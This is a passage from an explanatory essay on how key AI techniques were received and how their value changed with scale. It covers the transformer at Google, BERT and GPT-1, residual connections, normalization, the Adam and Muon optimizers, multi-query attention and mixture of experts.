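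Schuster's slides suggest that Google was not generally slow to turn research into products. It added attention to its translation service, which had a billion monthly users, about two years after the first paper on attention for translation. The transformer came out only months later. The 2017 results showed that it scored a couple of BLEU points higher and needed less compute to train, which was a reason to upgrade eventually but not to rebuild the system at once. Google began moving translation to transformers in 2018.

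Google Research's *The Google Brain Team* (2018), a review of the group's work in 2017, is a better indication of what the research leadership thought. It opens with AutoML, software that designs neural networks automatically, and presents this as a fundamental capability for any truly intelligent system. Attention gets one phrase, which describes it as an alternative to convolutional and recurrent models, in a list that also includes capsules (a new design for vision), hypernetworks and mixtures of experts. Several of the transformer's authors worked outside Brain, so the review may understate the company's interest. But it came out a month after the conference, and whoever wrote it plainly did not think the transformer was the group's most important work that year.

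Around the time of publication, according to his co-author Łukasz Kaiser, Shazeer proposed to Google's executives that they abandon the search index and train one huge transformer instead. Kaiser admits that he thought the idea was ridiculous. His account is believable because it reflects badly on him, and it means that Shazeer had something like today's general-purpose models in mind in 2017, though he did not persuade the people who controlled the budget.

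### GPT-1 and BERT

OpenAI, then a small laboratory, was quicker to try the transformer on general text. Soon after publication, OpenAI's chief researcher, Ilya Sutskever, suggested that his colleague Alec Radford work with it. Sutskever had led Google's 2014 translation work, which did not use attention. In June 2018 Radford and three colleagues published GPT-1.

In "Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training" (2018), OpenAI researchers used only the decoder half of the transformer, with 117 million weights, and trained it to predict the next word in about 7,000 unpublished books. They then trained it briefly on each of several language tasks, such as answering exam questions or judging whether one sentence follows from another. It set new records on 9 of the 12 datasets they tried. When they replaced the transformer with an LSTM and kept the rest of the procedure the same,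 the average score fell by 5.6 points. This was early, direct evidence that the transformer was a better base for a model trained once and reused for many tasks, a comparison the 2017 transformer paper had not made.

Four months later Jacob Devlin and three colleagues at Google published BERT, which used the encoder half of the transformer and had 340 million weights in its larger version. They hid 15% of the words in a large body of text and trained the network to fill them in from the words on both sides. After short additional training, BERT set records on eleven language tasks. It had a greater immediate effect on researchers than GPT-1, and many stopped designing a separate network for each language task and started with a pre-trained transformer instead. In October 2019 Google began using BERT in search and expected it to affect one in ten English-language queries in the United States.

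By the end of 2018, researchers had found that the transformer was a general tool for processing language, and Google had done as much as anyone to demonstrate it. BERT was good at ranking, classifying and finding answers in a passage but was not designed to write, so it suited a search engine that returns links. OpenAI kept developing models that generate text, and these eventually became general-purpose assistants.

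### Did Google ignore its own invention?

In the popular account, Google invented the transformer but failed to notice its importance, and OpenAI benefited instead. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023, "I don't think anyone at Google realized what it meant." The Brain team's review gives this account some support. So do the memories of several authors, who say that senior managers hardly ever asked them for updates, and the complaint of Aidan Gomez, the intern on the team, that the company wasn't adopting the technology.

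Altman's remark is wrong as a claim about everyone at Google, because Shazeer's proposal contradicts it. It is also wrong about language technology, because Google used transformers in translation within about a year, produced BERT and changed its search engine. Uszkoreit is more precise in saying that the people close to the work saw the potential, and that the harder question is why the company did not act on it.

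In January 2020, Google researchers described Meena, a transformer chatbot with 2.6 billion weights. Human judges marked whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. The average of those two percentages was 79% for Meena and 86% for people. Google did not release a public demonstration, citing safety and bias. A successor, LaMDA, announced in May 2021, was also not generally available when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022.

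The participants disagree about why Google let others go first. Some critics blame a bureaucracy that had become too attached to existing profits. Parmar is more forgiving, noting that Google had much more at stake than a start-up did. A chatbot's wrong answers embarrass a search company more than a laboratory, and its good answers could reduce clicks on the company's advertisements. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, argued in 2023 that letting others go first had been useful, because people had by then seen how such a product works. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the other explanations also come from people defending their own choices. The caution over safety, at least, was on record before ChatGPT existed.

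Uszkoreit thinks Google could have had a model like GPT-3 in 2019 or 2020. OpenAI published GPT-3 in mid-2020, so even by this optimistic estimate Google lost a lead of about a year. OpenAI also took more than five years after reading the transformer paper to release ChatGPT. In 2017 neither company had a finished product in mind.

The paper's eight authors had all left Google by 2023, but most of their departures are limited evidence that the company undervalued the transformer. Polosukhin left before the paper was finished, and Gomez was an undergraduate intern. Several of the others stayed for four years or more, and left when investors were eager to fund transformer start-ups. Shazeer's departure is stronger evidence, because he had wanted Google to build very large conversational models. In October 2021 he left to co-found Character.AI, a chatbot company, with Daniel De Freitas, who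 had led the work on Meena. In August 2024 Google brought both back in a deal that reportedly cost $2.7 billion.

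## Why did optimizers, normalization and residual connections get so little credit?

The 2017 transformer relied on three training tools from earlier work. It had a residual connection around every attention step, applied layer normalization to the result, and was trained with the Adam optimizer, which adjusted its weights. All three tools were less than three years old, and nearly every large language model since has used them or close variants. Popular accounts of modern AI credit attention and scale and seldom mention these tools. Researchers adopted them quickly but mostly regarded them as conveniences or as image recognition techniques.

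### Why deep networks were hard to train

The training algorithm adjusts each weight using its gradient, the rate at which the error changes as the weight changes. To find the gradient for a weight in an early layer, the algorithm works backwards from the output and multiplies together one factor for each layer. If each of 50 layers contributes a factor of 0.8, the product is about 0.00001, and the early layers hardly learn. This is called a vanishing gradient. If each contributes 1.2, the product is about 9,100, and a single update can ruin the network. This is called an exploding gradient. Sepp Hochreiter described the problem in a 1991 thesis, and the LSTM was a remedy for it in recurrent networks, where every word acts as another layer.

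Choosing the step size was also hard. The gradient shows which way to move a weight, but the developer decides how far. If the gradient for one weight is typically a hundred times larger than for another, a step size small enough for the first weight barely moves the second, and one large enough for the second makes the first overshoot until the error grows. Developers searched for workable step sizes by trial and error, sometimes using a different one for each layer.

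### Residual connections

In a residual network, each small group of layers computes a correction *F*(*x*), and the network adds it to the group's input:

*y* = *x* + *F*(*x*)

In the backward calculation, the factor for that group is now 1 plus the slope of *F*. If the slope is 0.02 in each of 50 groups, the factors multiply to 2.7, and if it is −0.02, they multiply to 0.36. Neither is far from 1, so the error signal reaches the early layers.

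Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber introduced a close relative of residual connections in *Highway Networks* (May 2015), where a learned gate controls how much of the input passes on unchanged. They trained networks hundreds of layers deep. Seven months later, Kaiming He and three colleagues at Microsoft Research removed the gate in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. They had noticed that a 56-layer network made more errors than a 20-layer one even on its own training images, although the extra layers could in principle just copy their input. They doubted that vanishing gradients were the cause, since their networks already used normalization.

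"Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" compared plain and residual networks on ImageNet, the standard test of sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. With 18 layers, the plain network was wrong on 27.94% of images and the residual one on 27.88%. With 34 layers, the error rate rose to 28.54% for the plain network and fell to 25.03% for the residual one. Anybody who had tried residual connections only at 18 layers would have found almost no gain in accuracy.

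Among these tools, only residual networks were recognized as important immediately. A combination of them, some with 152 layers, won the 2015 ImageNet competition, and the right answer was missing from its top five guesses for only 3.57% of images. The previous year's winner had 22 layers. Because the public contest ranked every entry on the same images, the result was independent evidence that the method worked. "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" won the best-paper award at CVPR, the main computer vision conference, in 2016. Kaiming He and his co-authors correctly expected the principle to work outside vision too. They could not have known that its main use would be in language models, and residual networks remained known mostly for image recognition.

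### Normalization

Ioffe and Szegedy, two Google researchers, introduced batch normalization in February 2015. For each unit in a layer, the network subtracts the mean of the unit's values across a batch of training examples and divides by their standard deviation. Two learned numbers can then rescale and shift the result. The next layer receives inputs in a steady range, so the developer can use larger weight updates without making training unstable. An image network with batch normalization matched the accuracy of the original network in 14 times fewer training steps.

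Batch normalization brought large gains and researchers adopted it widely, but its inventors' explanation was probably wrong. They thought it worked by keeping the distribution of each layer's inputs from drifting during training. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues at MIT reintroduced the drift by adding random noise after the normalization, and the networks still trained well. Santurkar's group argued instead that normalization makes the error change more smoothly as the weights change. So even the inventors had a weak basis for predicting where else the method would help.

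Batch normalization suits images better than text, because sentences differ in length and the statistics depend on which other examples are in the batch. Ba, Kiros and Hinton's *Layer Normalization* (2016) subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation of the values within one layer for a single example. The values 2, 4 and 6 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, whatever else is in the batch. Zhang and Sennrich (2019) then found that subtracting the mean was unnecessary. Their RMSNorm only divides by the root mean square, which turns 2, 4 and 6 into 0.46, 0.93 and 1.39. It matched layer normalization in quality and cut running time by 7% to 60%, depending on the model. Meta's Llama models use it, but removing one subtraction was unlikely to attract much attention.

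### Adam

Jimmy Ba, the first author of *Layer Normalization*, had already helped create Adam, the optimizer that the transformer used. Kingma and Ba (2014) designed Adam to combine the strengths of AdaGrad, which worked well when gradients were sparse, and RMSProp, which worked well when the objective changed over time. RMSProp had no paper, so Kingma and Ba cited a lecture from an online course instead.

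Adam keeps two running averages for every weight. One, *m*, tracks the gradient *g*, and the other, *v*, tracks its square:

*m* ← *β*<sub>1</sub>*m* + (1 − *β*<sub>1</sub>)*g*

*v* ← *β*<sub>2</sub>*v* + (1 − *β*<sub>2</sub>)*g*<sup>2</sup>

Both start at zero, so they are too small at first. Adam corrects this by dividing them by 1 − *β*<sub>1</sub><sup>*t*</sup> and 1 − *β*<sub>2</sub><sup>*t*</sup>, where *t* is the number of steps so far. With the corrected values *m̂* and *v̂*, it changes the weight by

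−*α* *m̂* / (√*v̂* + *ε*)

The recommended settings are *α* = 0.001, *β*<sub>1</sub> = 0.9, *β*<sub>2</sub> = 0.999 and *ε* = 10<sup>−8</sup>, where *ε* prevents division by zero. Suppose a weight has a gradient of 4 at the first step and −2 at the second.

| | Step 1 (*g* = 4) | Step 2 (*g* = −2) |
|---|---|---|
| *m* | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| *v* | 0.016 | 0.019984 |
| *m̂* | 4 | 0.842 |
| *v̂* | 16 | 9.997 |
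| Change in the weight | −0.001 | −0.00027 |

A gradient of 0.04 at the first step would also have moved the weight by 0.001, because the size of the gradient cancels out. This mostly solves the problem of weights whose gradients differ a hundredfold. The second gradient has the opposite sign from the first, so Adam moves the weight about a quarter as far at the second step. Without the correction for Adam's running averages starting at zero, the first step would have been about three times too large.

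The experiments in the Adam paper were small even for 2014. On a simple classifier of handwritten digits, Adam did about as well as SGD with momentum, the standard method, which uses one step size for all weights. On film reviews it matched AdaGrad. It was faster than its rivals on a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. On a convolutional image network, Kingma and Ba reported only a "marginal improvement" over SGD with momentum, and found that Adam's average of squared gradients was a poor guide for scaling the steps. Image recognition was then the field's showcase, so a reader could reasonably have concluded that Adam reduced hand-tuning a little and did not do much else. Kaiming He's team trained their residual networks with SGD and momentum.

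Of the 31 conference papers at ICLR 2015, 11 got a talk, including the one on attention for translation. Adam got only a poster because the organisers did not rank it among the top third. They must have had some interest in practical work and optimization, since they gave talks to a speed test of convolution software and a study of how optimization behaves in neural networks.

Adam was more popular with users. Weary Travelers' *Adam*, an undated blog post, reported that the paper had 150,000 citations, and when ICLR honoured the paper in 2025, the organisers described Adam as the default for countless models. But the citations are poor evidence that people recognized Adam's importance for AI capabilities, because most of them probably just record which optimizer an experiment used.

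The theory behind Adam held up less well than the method. Kingma and Ba had included a proof that, on convex problems (those where the error forms a single valley), Adam's average performance approaches that of the best fixed choice of weights. In 2018 Reddi, Kale and Kumar found an error in the proof and a simple problem on which Adam fails. If the gradient cycles through 3, −1 and −1, its total is positive, so the weight should fall. But if the running averages have almost no memory, dividing by √*v̂* turns every gradient into roughly 1 or −1, and the weight goes down once and up twice in each cycle. Reddi, Kale and Kumar's fix prevents the divisor from shrinking. One reviewer, whose report is in a dataset on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, called it "both principled and practical".

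Most practitioners kept using Adam. Kingma and Ba had said themselves that its convergence guarantee didn't cover neural networks, whose error surfaces aren't convex. A more useful change was AdamW, which conference reviewers at first rejected. Developers often shrink all weights slightly at each step to stop them growing too large, a practice called weight decay. Adam's division by √*v̂* distorted this shrinkage, so AdamW applies it separately. AdamW became the standard optimizer for language models.

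### What small experiments could not show

Adam became more valuable when other people built the transformer, a network that needed it. The transformer paper's first reviewer reported that plain stochastic gradient descent seemed to fail on the new network, but Kingma and Ba could not have run that comparison in 2014 because the transformer did not exist. A careful reader of their paper would have seen a marginal gain on image networks and a larger one on toy problems, with no way of knowing which better represented future networks.

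The estimated benefit of each technique also depends on which others are already in the network. Batch normalization made it possible to train plain networks of 30 or more layers, which let He's team see that extra depth was making them worse. Residual connections fixed that problem and made much deeper networks worth building.

### Muon

Muon, a newer optimizer, is a test of whether developers have become better at spotting important ideas. Keller Jordan, a machine learning researcher, described it in a 2024 blog post and never published it at a conference. Muon proved itself in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed error as quickly as possible on eight graphics chips. varunneal, a contributor to this line of work, quotes Jordan as saying of published optimizer results, "I only trust speedruns." PyTorch, the organisation behind the leading software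 library for neural networks, reports that Muon improved training speed in the contest by 35% over AdamW.

Adam treats every weight separately. Muon uses the fact that a layer's weights form a matrix. An update to that matrix is usually strong in a few directions and weak in the rest, so training neglects whatever lies in the weak ones. Muon takes the running average of the gradient and makes its strength roughly equal in all directions. An exact calculation would be slow, so Muon repeatedly applies a formula that acts on each strength *s* as

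*s* ← 3.4445*s* − 4.7750*s*<sup>3</sup> + 2.0315*s*<sup>5</sup>

A strength of 0.1 becomes 0.34 after one round and 0.99 after two. Later rounds keep it between about 0.7 and 1.1, which is close enough to 1 in practice.

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, adopted Muon within months. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, found that its advantage shrank in larger and longer runs because some weights grew too big. They added weight decay and scaled each matrix's update according to its shape. With these changes, Muon needed about 52% of AdamW's compute to reach the same error in tests on models with 0.4 to 1.5 billion weights. They then trained Moonlight, a model with 16 billion weights. Partway through training, it solved 37.2% of the problems on a coding benchmark, compared with 29.3% for an otherwise identical model trained with AdamW, but the two scored about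 the same on MMLU (60.4 and 60.2).

By mid-2025 Moonshot had used a variant of Muon to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights. *Effective Quantization of Muon Optimizer States* (2025) also lists GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Zhipu, among the very large models trained with Muon. PyTorch also lists GLM-4.5's successor, GLM-5, which has 744 billion weights.

Later comparisons mostly confirm that Muon is better but find a smaller saving. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found that Muon needed 10 to 15% fewer tokens (the word fragments that models read) to reach the same error. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Wen, Hall and colleagues tuned eleven optimizers with equal care and found that many advertised 2× speedups came from comparison with a badly tuned AdamW. Correcting one setting in a widely copied recipe could double AdamW's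 speed. Compared with well-tuned AdamW, Muon and its relatives were up to 1.4 times as fast in models with about 0.1 billion weights, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. In *AdamW or Muon?*, an independent blogger, lucaslingle, trained models with 4.7 billion weights and got nearly equal errors, 2.243 for AdamW and 2.237 for Muon.

A weak baseline doesn't obviously explain Moonshot's larger figure, because Liu and colleagues tuned AdamW's settings and reused them for Muon. But they tested only one ratio of data to model size, and Wen and colleagues got their 1.1 with eight times as much data per weight. Moonshot's fitted curves also imply that Muon's advantage shrinks slowly as compute grows, although the difference between the curves is small enough that rounding matters. A saving of 10 to 15% seems a safer guess than one of nearly half, and it would still be a lot of compute in today's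 largest training runs.

The comparison between optimizers also depends on batch size, the amount of text a model processes between updates. Larger batches let a developer spread the work over more chips. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 72 billion weights at NVIDIA and found that AdamW deteriorated at very large batches, while Muon stayed stable at up to 100 million tokens. A speed ratio measured at one batch size does not capture this advantage. The 72-billion-weight model did better with Muon on a coding test (65.8 against 57.6) but worse on a set of hard mathematics problems (75.6 against 80.2).

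*Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) raises a serious doubt about whether lower pre-training error is the right target. Li, Gai and colleagues pre-trained nearly 600 small models at Carnegie Mellon, then fine-tuned them on narrower tasks in about 29,000 runs. Muon always gave lower error after pre-training, but with enough pre-training data, the AdamW models learned the new tasks with less damage to what they already knew. The reversal came at 320 tokens per weight for models with 30 million weights, and at 10 for models with 600 million. If that trend continued, AdamW should do better at fine-tuning in any large model. Moonshot found the opposite with Moonlight, which was pre-trained on about 78 tokens per weight before Liu and colleagues fine-tuned it. The version trained with Muon throughout scored 68.0 on school mathematics problems,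 against 64.6 for the version trained with AdamW throughout. The disagreement remains open because one group measured error and the other benchmark scores, on different kinds of network.

Developers recognized Muon's importance for capabilities faster than Adam's, if recognition is measured by spending. Jordan's speedrun record dates from October 2024, and a trillion-weight model trained with Muon followed about nine months later. When Adam appeared in 2014, there was no comparable investment to make. By 2025 pre-training was so expensive that any saving was clearly valuable, and Muon had already been partly tested in an open contest. PyTorch now includes Muon, with options for Jordan's and Moonshot's versions.

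The idea behind Muon took much longer to be recognized. David Carlson and colleagues trained networks with updates equalised in this way in 2015, the year Adam appeared at ICLR, but without momentum and with a slower calculation. A 2022 attempt performed worse than well-tuned SGD with momentum. It equalised the gradient before averaging, whereas Muon averages first, and few reviewers would have expected the order to matter so much.

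### Could other tools have done the same job?

The modest credit was about right if somebody would soon have invented an equivalent of each tool, because then no single tool mattered much for capabilities. Much of the evidence supports this. Kingma and Ba noted that Adam without its correction for starting at zero is a form of RMSProp with momentum, which already existed, and in their test Adam did "equal or better". Highway networks came out months before residual networks. Wen and colleagues found that all the optimizers that treat weights separately ran at about the speed of AdamW once tuned, and that Muon and other matrix methods, including SOAP, performed similarly to one another. Khona and colleagues found SOAP slightly ahead of Muon. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists Muon as one of more than a dozen changes that together cut the record from 45 minutes to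 under three.

The comparison of tuned optimizers is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of its alternatives to AdamW are descended from Adam. They show that Adam is easy to replace now, but RMSProp is a better guide to how replaceable it was in 2014. Judging by RMSProp, training without Adam would have been less convenient and more runs might have failed, but the field would probably have reached the transformer at about the same time.

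The same argument works better for some tools than for others. In *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts* (2023), Bobby He and colleagues trained transformers without normalization as quickly as ordinary ones by carefully choosing the starting weights and a few other details. When they also removed the residual connections, the networks needed about five times as many training steps to catch up. That difference is far larger than any speedup measured for Muon, and it remained after eight years of progress in learning to train without these connections. Some version of the residual connection therefore mattered greatly for capabilities, even if Highway Networks could have supplied it.

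An official who held back Adam in 2014 would have achieved very little, because a similar optimizer, RMSProp, had already appeared in an online lecture. Restricting all work on training deep networks would have mattered a great deal, but that work was a large part of machine learning at the time.

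## Why do some techniques look weak until they are scaled up?

Residual connections barely helped an 18-layer network but greatly improved a 34-layer one, so even an accurate experiment at the smaller size would have been misleading. Several other ideas behind current AI, including the transformer, looked weaker in small tests than they later proved to be, and most of them needed more compute to show their value.

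### A gain that varies with compute

A method's compute-equivalent gain can depend on the amount of compute. If an old method needs compute *C* to reach a certain error, and a new one needs *C*/*f*(*C*), then *f*(*C*) is the new method's gain at that scale. A value below 1 means the new method is worse there. Researchers often report only the value of *f* at the one amount of compute they tried.

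A model's error falls roughly as a power of compute. Error here means the error above the minimum any model could reach, which isn't zero because text is never perfectly predictable. Let *x* be compute in units of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP, and suppose the old method's error is 2.0*x*<sup>−0.05</sup>. A new method with an error of 1.9*x*<sup>−0.05</sup> has the same slope. Because the curves are so flat, the old method needs (2.0/1.9)<sup>20</sup>, or about 2.8, times as much compute to match this 5% lower error. The ratio is the same at every scale, so the gain would show up in a test of any size.

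Another new method starts out worse but improves faster, with an error of 2.4*x*<sup>−0.1</sup>:

| Compute (FLOP) | Old method's error | New method's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>15</sup> | 2.000 | 2.400 | 0.16 |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | 1.589 | 1.514 | 1.6 |
| 10<sup>19</sup> | 1.262 | 0.955 | 16 |
| 10<sup>21</sup> | 1.002 | 0.603 | 160 |

For example, the old method's error at 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP is 1.262. Solving 2.4*x*<sup>−0.1</sup> = 1.262 gives *x* ≈ 620, so the new method reaches the same error with 6.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, about a sixteenth as much.

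A researcher who ran only the smallest test would conclude that the new method needs six times as much compute and probably drop it. The curves cross at about 4 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP. If the old method's exponent is *a* and the new one's is *b*, the gain grows in proportion to *C*<sup>1 − *a*/*b*</sup>, where *C* is compute. Here that is the square root of compute.

### The transformer against the LSTM

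Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT measured curves like these for real networks in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (first posted in November 2025 and since revised). They trained transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million weights, and LSTMs with about 1.6 to 20.5 million, on text from the web. They tuned the learning rate separately for each type of network, then fitted a power law to the lowest errors each type reached at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP and above. The final runs took three days on eight GPUs.

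The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loose error target and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. Extrapolating to the compute that language models used in 2017 gives a ratio of about 77. The fitted exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer, so the ratio nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute.

Most other improvements were small. Gundlach's team changed one component of a small transformer at a time (an ablation), and no change gave as much as a factor of 2. Normalizing before each step instead of after it gave a factor of 1.87. Adam gave 1.67 over SGD with momentum, a newer way of marking word positions gave 1.44, and a newer activation function (the nonlinear formula inside each layer) gave 1.17. Changing the step-size schedule made less than a 5% difference.

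These gains didn't multiply. Multiplying the separate estimates, including the one for the switch from the LSTM, gives a combined gain of 21.7, but the measured gain from the LSTM to the modern transformer was 7.9. For four later refinements to the original transformer, the predicted combined gain was 3.55 and the measured gain was 1.33. The MIT group compares this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, which might then run worse than a Model T did. An ablation can therefore exaggerate the value of the component it removes.

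Later refinements to the transformer barely changed its scaling exponent, which was 0.089 for the early version and 0.093 for the modern one. So in these tests, the large gain that grew with scale came from the switch to the transformer.

Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, their figure for 2023 training budgets, and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM. The switch to the transformer contributed a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction (a better balance between model size and training data) a factor of 3.7, and everything else together a factor of 2.6. Because the factors multiply, the team compared their logarithms, and on that scale the transformer and the Chinchilla correction make up the 88% share mentioned earlier.

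The figure of 3,360 is sensitive to the gap between the two exponents. When the team varied that gap by 25% either way, while holding the error at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction still accounted for most of the total, so the ranking of causes is more certain than the size of the gain.

The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage. It had one layer, and although a two-layer version did worse at every size Gundlach's team tried, those sizes were tiny. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but the team found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. Better tuning might narrow the gap, but the gap would keep growing unless tuning also changed the slope.

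### Is it progress or just more compute?

Anson Ho and colleagues compared hundreds of language models in 2024 and concluded that better methods had cut the compute needed for a given performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The improvements that Gundlach's team could identify add up to less than a hundredfold in small networks. At 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, progress since the LSTM might be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would give in ten years. If a few gains grow with compute, that could explain why the earlier estimate is so much larger.

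Developers were increasing compute throughout the period, so the growing benefit of one old idea could have looked like a steady stream of new ones. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, describes a hypothetical in which developers switch to transformers in 2018 and then change only the scale. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times larger at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale, Ho's method records a tenfold improvement in algorithms, even though the algorithms have not changed since the switch.

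The 22,000-fold estimate may be too high. Parker Whitfill pointed out that Ho's statistics assumed all laboratories had equally good methods at any given date. The laboratories with the most compute may also have had the best methods, and correcting for this could make annual progress up to nine times slower. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, accepted that this was potentially a devastating rebuttal. That admission deserves some weight because it counts against Ho's own paper.

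Ho also doubts the MIT extrapolation because it stretches small experiments across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Gundlach's team ran no experiments on data, which Ho suspects matters a great deal. Their total of 3,360 is within a factor of 6.5 of Ho's, but both figures are too uncertain for this rough agreement to confirm either one. The measured difference in slope is better evidence, but it covers only small networks.

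A group at the University of Chicago tested several techniques at two sizes. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, trained small versions of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, and measured each technique's gain over a plain version:

| Technique | Gain at about 50 million weights | Gain at about 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
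| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |

Sparse attention lets each word draw on only some of the earlier words. The Chicago group classed it and multi-query attention as "compute-dependent" because both made the smaller model worse but had almost no effect on the larger one. They classed the other two techniques as "compute-independent", although their gains were smaller in the larger model.

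The experiment is only suggestive. The larger model was only about twice the size of the smaller one, and the runs stopped after 50,000 steps, while full training of the larger model would take about 600,000. The larger model also reached a lower error with sparse attention than without it (3.418 against 3.542), which is hard to reconcile with a gain below 1.

Sanderson and colleagues used the 2017 translation results to estimate that the transformer gave a 20- to 50-fold compute saving. That range compares a single transformer with an ensemble of convolutional networks, which uses much more compute than a single network to gain about one point of BLEU. Against a single convolutional network, the base transformer saved only about two-thirds of the compute. Gundlach's extrapolated figure of 77 is for a different task and a different rival, so it does little to corroborate the estimate.

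### Images and memory

The transformer looked weak again when researchers first applied it to image recognition on its own. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google introduced the Vision Transformer, which cut each picture into small squares and processed them as if they were words. After training on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, it was a few percentage points less accurate than residual networks of similar size. After training on about 300 million pictures, followed by brief further training on ImageNet, the largest version got 88.55% of ImageNet images right. A large residual network trained on the same 300 million pictures got 87.54% and took about four times as much computing time to train.

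A convolutional network has a built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels are related. A transformer has to learn this from examples, so it does worse when there are few of them, but the assumption doesn't limit it when there are many. "An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words" (2020) tested a transformer on a large image collection internal to Google. Anyone outside the company who tried the same design on ImageNet alone would have correctly found that it did worse than a comparable convolutional network.

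Noam Shazeer proposed multi-query attention in 2019. When a transformer writes text, it keeps the keys and values of all earlier words in memory so that it doesn't have to recompute them. In multi-query attention, the heads keep separate queries but share one set of keys and values, which divides the memory needed to store keys and values by the number of heads.

Multi-query attention barely affected translation quality. Sanderson and colleagues quote Shazeer's BLEU scores as 28.5 with it and 28.4 without, while another measure of prediction quality got slightly worse. Training took about the same time per word, so the compute-equivalent gain was about 1. The time to produce each word did fall, from 46 microseconds to 3.8. But Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, explains that the benefits were not obvious because memory was not a major concern for the small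 models of 2019.

The memory a transformer needs for keys and values grows with the size of the model and the length of the text. The original transformer had six decoder layers, each storing 512 numbers for keys and 512 for values per word. At two bytes per number, a fifty-word sentence takes about 0.6 megabytes. A hypothetical model with 100 layers and 12,000 numbers each for keys and values would need 480 gigabytes for a text of 100,000 words, more than a single graphics chip holds. If that model had 100 attention heads, sharing one set of keys and values among them would reduce this to 4.8 gigabytes.

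The large language models Falcon, PaLM and StarCoder later adopted multi-query attention. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* credits it with making long texts practical for transformers, with some loss of quality that later variants mostly recovered. Measuring training compute alone would have missed nearly all of this benefit. Shazeer's paper reported the twelvefold speedup in 2019, before the models that needed it existed.

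### Mixture of experts

Each transformer layer contains attention and a feed-forward network. The feed-forward networks process each token's vector separately and hold most of the model's weights. A mixture-of-experts model replaces a layer's feed-forward network with many such networks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to one or a few of them. The model can then have far more weights without doing more computation per token. Shazeer and colleagues first used the idea in language models in 2017, between the layers of an LSTM.

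For some years it was unclear whether the benefit of routing would last as models grew. In *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022), Clark, de las Casas and colleagues at DeepMind trained 168 models with up to 512 experts. Routing helped at every size they tried, but it helped less as the models grew. Their fitted formula implied that the benefit would disappear at 937 billion weights in use per token for the best of three routing methods, and at about 84 billion for the other two. They recommended routing for models that use up to 1.3 billion weights per token.

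Two years later, Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, reached the opposite conclusion. They estimated that an ordinary transformer needs 20 times as much compute to match a mixture-of-experts model trained with 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, and over 40 times as much beyond 10<sup>25</sup>. They traced the disagreement to two variables that earlier researchers had held fixed.

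Mixture-of-experts models looked weak partly because Clark's team trained every model on 130 billion tokens, whatever its size, which left the larger ones undertrained. These models need more text than ordinary ones before they do well, because each expert sees only part of it, but they improve faster once they have it. Expert size was another factor. Developers usually made each expert as large as the network it replaced, while Krajewski's team split the experts into smaller ones so that the router could match them to tokens more precisely. Clark and colleagues had warned that their cutoffs depended strongly on the number of tokens and would probably rise with more, so a reader who remembered only the cutoffs would have underrated the method.

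The figures of 20 and 40 may be too high. Krajewski and colleagues trained models with at most 3.7 billion weights, so the second figure is a long extrapolation. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company. They also found that the gain grows with compute, but predicted a gain of only a little over 7 at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. To test this prediction, they trained two models on the same trillion tokens: a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion weights, which uses 0.85 billion per token, and an ordinary model with 6.1 billion weights. The mixture-of-experts model slightly outperformed the ordinary one with less than a seventh of the compute.

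Of these figures, 7 is the best supported because of that direct comparison. Theorists are still working out where the gain comes from. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) examines when extra experts mainly change the constant in the error curve and when they change the exponent. If only the constant changes, the gain stays the same as compute grows.

Gundlach's team assumed a fixed gain of 2 for mixture of experts, based on earlier comparisons. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that this understates how much of the field's progress depends on scale. The objection is reasonable for models built since 2023, but a gain of 2 may be right for earlier ones, because developers had not yet worked out how to size the experts.

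### A method that scales the other way

Some techniques work best in small tests. Developers normally filter web text before training, discarding pages that look like spam, are repetitive or are in the wrong language. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared five filters with no filter on a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The loosest filter kept about half of the text and the strictest kept 2.1%.

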